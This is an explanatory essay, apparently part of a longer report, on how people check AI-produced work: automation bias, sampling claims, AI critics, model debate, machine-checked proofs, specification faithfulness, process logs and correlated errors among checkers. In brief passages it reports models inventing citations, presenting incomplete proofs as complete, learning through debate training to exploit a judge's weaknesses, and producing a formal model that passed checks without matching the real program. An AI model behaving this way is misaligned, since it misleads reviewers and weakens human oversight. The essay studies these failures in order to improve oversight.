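Experts may also defer to AI suggestions that come with no argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience gave only partial protection. The suggestions were categories, so fluent wording can't have caused the effect. The review notes that the studies it found did not test whether fluency makes the effect worse.

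A correct suggestion doesn't necessarily help a specialist much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced that benefit.

Clinicians do much better with notes produced by speech recognition. Their review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, probably because they could check the draft against their independent memory of what they said or heard. Omissions remain hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. In simulations with AI-written notes, editing each draft took about 4.5 minutes on average, a substantial addition to a short appointment.

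Research reports take far longer to check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that checking 53 pieces of AI-produced research, at three working days each, would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months.

### Do better models make checking easier?

Newer models produce much more correct work, which is a reason not to worry too much about these results. Liu recounts that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had found the proof while working with Claude, and he released it in a form that a computer can check, so nobody has to rely on how convincing it sounds. The reviewers in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no major scientific error in the part they checked.

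*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August. It found no confirmed substantive error in a main result. One reviewer had mistakenly reported an error because software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. When AI work is accurate, reviewers' own mistakes can make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

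These ten results are not typical AI output, though, because OpenAI chose them for publication and supplied computer-checked versions. The 722 manuscripts from October had fewer safeguards. Liu reports that in all 11 OpenAI preprints listed in a comparison, a checking program found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed. Liu, who works on such programs, presents the comparison as a selection, so it doesn't show how common mistakes are in the rest.

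Fewer errors per answer can still mean more undetected errors in total. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers a week, 10% of them are wrong, and reviewers miss 45% of the errors, so 45 get through. Its successor gives 10,000 answers a week and only 2% are wrong, but reviewers miss 70% of the errors because errors have become rare, so 140 get through. The two miss rates come from a fingerprint experiment by Growns and colleagues. Each approved answer is now less likely to be wrong, but the reviewers' organisation has about three times as many mistakes to deal with.

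Output that marked its uncertain parts would save reviewers much of this work. In the second First Proof batch, at least five of the 22 unsuccessful submissions included an admission that they were incomplete, although one then continued as if the problem had been solved. The organisers' summaries mention no such admission in the five failures by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro working alone. It had been prompted not to stop until it had a complete proof, so the instructions may be as much to blame as the model. Three of the five admissions came from a system whose software had inserted disclaimers into some outputs after technical failures. These admissions are therefore weak evidence that models have become better at recognising gaps in their own work.

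In the project's third batch, in October 2026, a wrong proof could score below zero for correctness, while a blank page or a result presented as partial scored zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Training with such a scale would encourage a model to admit what it couldn't prove rather than bluff, provided that the graders could find the errors.

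## Extending expert checking with tools, critics and proofs

Suppose a model writes a report with 200 factual claims, four of which it has invented. At ten minutes a claim, a specialist would need more than 33 hours to check them all. Most reviewers will check only some, or let software do part of the work.

### What a random sample can find

A specialist who checks 20 claims at random spends a little over three hours. Even if that specialist never makes a mistake, the sample will contain none of the four inventions about 65% of the time:

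$$\frac{180}{200}\times\frac{179}{199}\times\frac{178}{198}\times\frac{177}{197} \approx 0.65$$

Each fraction is the chance that one more invented claim is among the 180 unchecked claims. Checking 100 claims reduces the chance of missing all four inventions to about 6%, but the chance of finding all four is also about 6%, and on average two will remain in the report. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to reject a report, but it is unlikely to find every invention that needs to be removed.

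A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a report contained 26 fabricated claims, an expert who checked a sample of 20 claims would still find all of them correct about 5% of the time.

The specialist can do better by focusing on obscure claims. If Kalai and colleagues are right that models invent obscure facts most often, three of the four inventions might be among the 50 most obscure claims. Checking 20 of those 50 would find at least one invention 79% of the time, compared with 35% for 20 claims chosen from the whole report.

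### AI critics

An AI critic takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a passage it flags as faulty. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review code.

Training a critic on people's ratings could teach it only to sound convincing. To reduce this risk, the researchers paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and record what they had done. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could see which critiques had found it. To keep the bugs from being too easy, the contractors also tried to write ones that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts.

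CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because people wrote fewer comments.

The critics that found the most real bugs, though, also tended to report the most imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust the length of CriticGPT's reviews with a single setting, which acted as a decision threshold: longer reviews found more bugs but contained more false or trivial complaints. Teams of people and CriticGPT achieved a better tradeoff than changing the setting could. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, their reviews included about as many real problems as the critic found alone and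 fewer imaginary ones. People working alone still reported the fewest imaginary problems.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of these cases, found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who had no critique gave such answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from reviewers accepting mistaken critiques.

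A critic that raises many false alarms can still save a lot of work. Suppose it flags three of the four inventions in the 200-claim report, along with 10% of the 196 genuine claims. The specialist then has about 23 claims to check and will find three inventions, whereas checking 23 claims at random would find an average of about 0.5. But the fourth invention stays in the report, and the specialist may now be less inclined to look for it.

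CriticGPT was tested on short pieces of code, and bugs that people plant differ from those that models produce. Its model is also long out of date. But more elaborate arrangements don't necessarily help. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules of how a program should behave. For example, a shop's website might accept the same voucher twice. Ordinary testing tools rarely detect these bugs because they don't make the program crash. Anthropic found that the simplest methods worked best.

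### Debate between models

A critic's comments may be wrong, and a reviewer who couldn't find the fault may not be able to judge the criticism. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides between them. The researchers hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, after seeing any from earlier rounds. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Every question had two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right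 about 50% of the time.

| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. Persuasiveness seems to do less harm when an equally persuasive debater argues the other side.

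Much of the benefit arose because the judges could not read the story and depended on the debaters for information about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, using only AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. Where the text was hidden, debate also beat answering without help, but it did not beat answering with the text available. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, a judge weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from the debate. A reviewer who can open the source should therefore read it rather than rely on a debate between models.

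These experiments used models that are now more than two years old, and later results have been mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But many of these claims were probably in the models' training data, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the models judged the arguments better.

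Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics such as mirror life. They balanced the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single adviser made no significant difference.

That success is smaller than it sounds. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the true accuracy after debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes the level expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start lower than the other single-judge groups, which began at about 51%, so some of its rise may be a return to that level.

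Human judges' more confident verdicts were more often correct. When Carro and colleagues combined two groups of judges and kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. But only 28% of the verdicts remained, and someone would have to check the rest another way.

When AI judges had no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another study, training models through debate made them better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

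These experiments don't settle whether debate would help specialists, because Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts, Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges, and Kenton and colleagues used models as judges. A mathematician refereeing a proof has the whole text and can already follow most of it, so a debate would have to point out the faulty step rather than supply missing information.

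There is also some evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

Most people who use a chatbot have a single adviser and no opposing debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this situation mathematically. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in checking. If each happened 10% of the time, up to 20% of false claims could survive one round of questioning.

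### Proofs that a computer checks

Critiques and debates still require somebody to decide whom to believe. A machine-checked proof removes that decision for claims that follow from definitions and logic. The author writes both the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the rules and from results already proved. If any step is invalid, the whole proof fails, however well the author explains it.

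A proof checker would not have accepted, on the citation alone, the invented theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed to a real paper. It accepts an appeal to an earlier theorem only if that theorem also has a proof or the author declares it as an assumption. Readers can list a proof's assumptions automatically instead of searching for them.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports the first computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Claude completed the computer-checked proof in September 2026 after working largely on its own for 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. No person could referee a proof that long, but the checker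 verifies it, so a mathematician only has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

The same method works for software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, including those no test has tried. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, so they don't rely on a model's description of what the program does.

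The guarantee is narrower than "123 safe libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers 239 specific test programs, given inputs smaller than 64 MB and run on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish without a crash or a memory error, but they may still give wrong answers. For example, an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy the same kind of theorem.

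Proof also can't help with most of the 200 claims in the report, because no set of axioms implies that a patient existed or that a court decided a case.

### Does the statement mean what its author intended?

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two forms of this problem. The formal model may not match the real program, and the specification, which formally describes what the program should do, may not match what its users need. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but other researchers have measured it.

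Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an existing method for generating verified programs. On one set of simple tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the checker had confirmed properties such as that the program would eventually stop, but not that its answer was correct. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of a single percentage rather than the method, which was never meant to prove more.

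Requiring a specification helps only if it is strong enough. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their system, every accepted program had to satisfy a named specification, but 11.5% of the programs in one set and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests.

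A very small error in translating a mathematical statement into a formal language can change its meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about functions that reach a highest point. The correct version requires one point that is at least as high as every other. If the translator reverses the order of the conditions, the statement becomes "for every point, there is a point at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Formal languages also have conventions that surprise mathematicians. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists this among the common sources of wrong translations.

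Sometimes the problem is in the source text. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost some context when extracted.

The most worrying translations for oversight are those that hide an error. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from *FaithformBench* (2026). A model had to translate the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model translated x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

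*LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, had a similar problem. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). A common cause was that the student's faulty step wouldn't compile, so the software kept adjusting the translation until it did, which repaired the mistake. A tool that translates correct work faithfully can therefore be much less reliable on the errors it is supposed to expose.

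Another model can't simply take over this judgement. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that models had written. They also describe a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of Etcd's method, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. A reviewer who knew the textbook but not the program might well have approved it.

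Comparison with the real program is a better check. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write Lean copies of functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code. They compared each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and accepted a function only after a second agent had reviewed it. By November 2026 they had accepted 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports. People can test a specification similarly by giving it answers they know are wrong. For example, a specification for finding the largest number is faulty if it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7.

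Some faults lie outside the proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a verified compression program that was still exposed to a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in verified cryptographic code from another company, Cryspen, two of them in the specification. The two companies were in a public dispute, but others can check a bug in a published specification. The Ethereum Foundation's account of one verification project gives human reviewers a place to start by listing what readers must still trust, including the specification, the translation into Lean, the theorem statements and any assumptions.

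### Records of how an answer was produced

For claims about the outside world, the nearest thing to provenance is a process record, a log of what a model did while producing an answer. It might include the searches the model made, the pages it opened, the code it ran and the results. A program can compare every claim in a 200-claim report with the log in seconds. A person should first check the claims that cite a paper the model never opened or a figure that none of its calculations produced.

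How far a record of a model's work can be trusted depends on who kept it. The software that runs the model's searches can log each one as it happens. The model's own account is more like a seller's story about a painting's previous owners. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on that kind of account when they took ChatGPT's word.

Khan and colleagues gave their judges a simple, trustworthy tool. When a debater quoted the story, a program searched the text and marked the quotation as verified only if it matched exactly. The judges could not see the story, but they could rely on the mark, so debaters could no longer pass off invented quotations as real. Debaters could still quote out of context, because the mark showed only that the words were in the story.

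A log has the same weakness. It can show that a model opened a paper, but not that the paper supports the sentence. It may also be incomplete:

- The model may rely on something it learned in training, which leaves no trace in the log even when it is true.
- It may hand part of the work to another model or an outside service that keeps no log.
- A user may run the model ten times and keep only the log of the most attractive answer.
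- A web page may change after the model has read it, unless the software saved a copy.

The first of these causes false alarms, and the others can cause misses. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence of invention, like a gap in a painting's ownership record. The evidence is stronger when the task required a record. If a model reports the result of an experiment it was supposed to run, but a complete log shows that it ran no code, the model almost certainly invented the result.

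Researchers' own records can be incomplete too. Vempaty and colleagues mention an internal audit in which about 27% of accepted program parts did not refer to their specification. They add that confirming the figure would require the original records for each part and the number sampled.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Adding a second checker seems an easy way to catch more errors. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on exactly the same items, both will miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. For cases in between, let r be the correlation between their misses:

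$$\text{share missed by both} = 0.2^2 + r \times 0.2 \times 0.8$$

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |

Blind verification keeps examiners from influencing each other's opinions, but it doesn't give them different abilities. Language models are trained on much the same text, so they may miss the same errors even when none has access to the others' answers.

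Several studies suggest that different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to test questions. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors. Using the two best models, or models from two suppliers, therefore doesn't guarantee independent checks.

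*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast real events. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Although the human figures come from other research with different questions, the gap is large. Some correlation is inevitable because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong at once. Both figures measure errors in forecasts rather than missed fabrications, so they can't be used directly in the formula above.

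In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because the models shared errors and partly because weaker models could outvote the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but fifteen attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a right answer, and a reviewer wouldn't know which one it was.

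In Carro and colleagues' AI panels, going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Letting the seven judges discuss the debate improved accuracy when they were a mix of models and personas (58% to 64%), but not when all were copies of one model (51% to 48%). In the uniform panels, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and did so more often when the minority was right.

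Mixing models can still be worthwhile, as it was with Litvak's AI reviewers. How much two checkers' misses overlap depends on the task, so an organisation has to measure the overlap on its own work. It can plant 100 errors, have both checkers examine all the items separately, and count the errors that both miss. If each misses 20 and 15 are the same, the second checker has caught only five of the errors the first missed, instead of the 16 expected if their misses were independent.

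Checks that fail for different reasons are more likely to be independent than two opinions on the same text. A catalogue search fails when the catalogue has a gap, a proof checker's verdict misleads when the theorem was stated incorrectly, and a specialist may overlook a faulty step when tired. The specialist's tiredness has little to do with whether the catalogue is complete.
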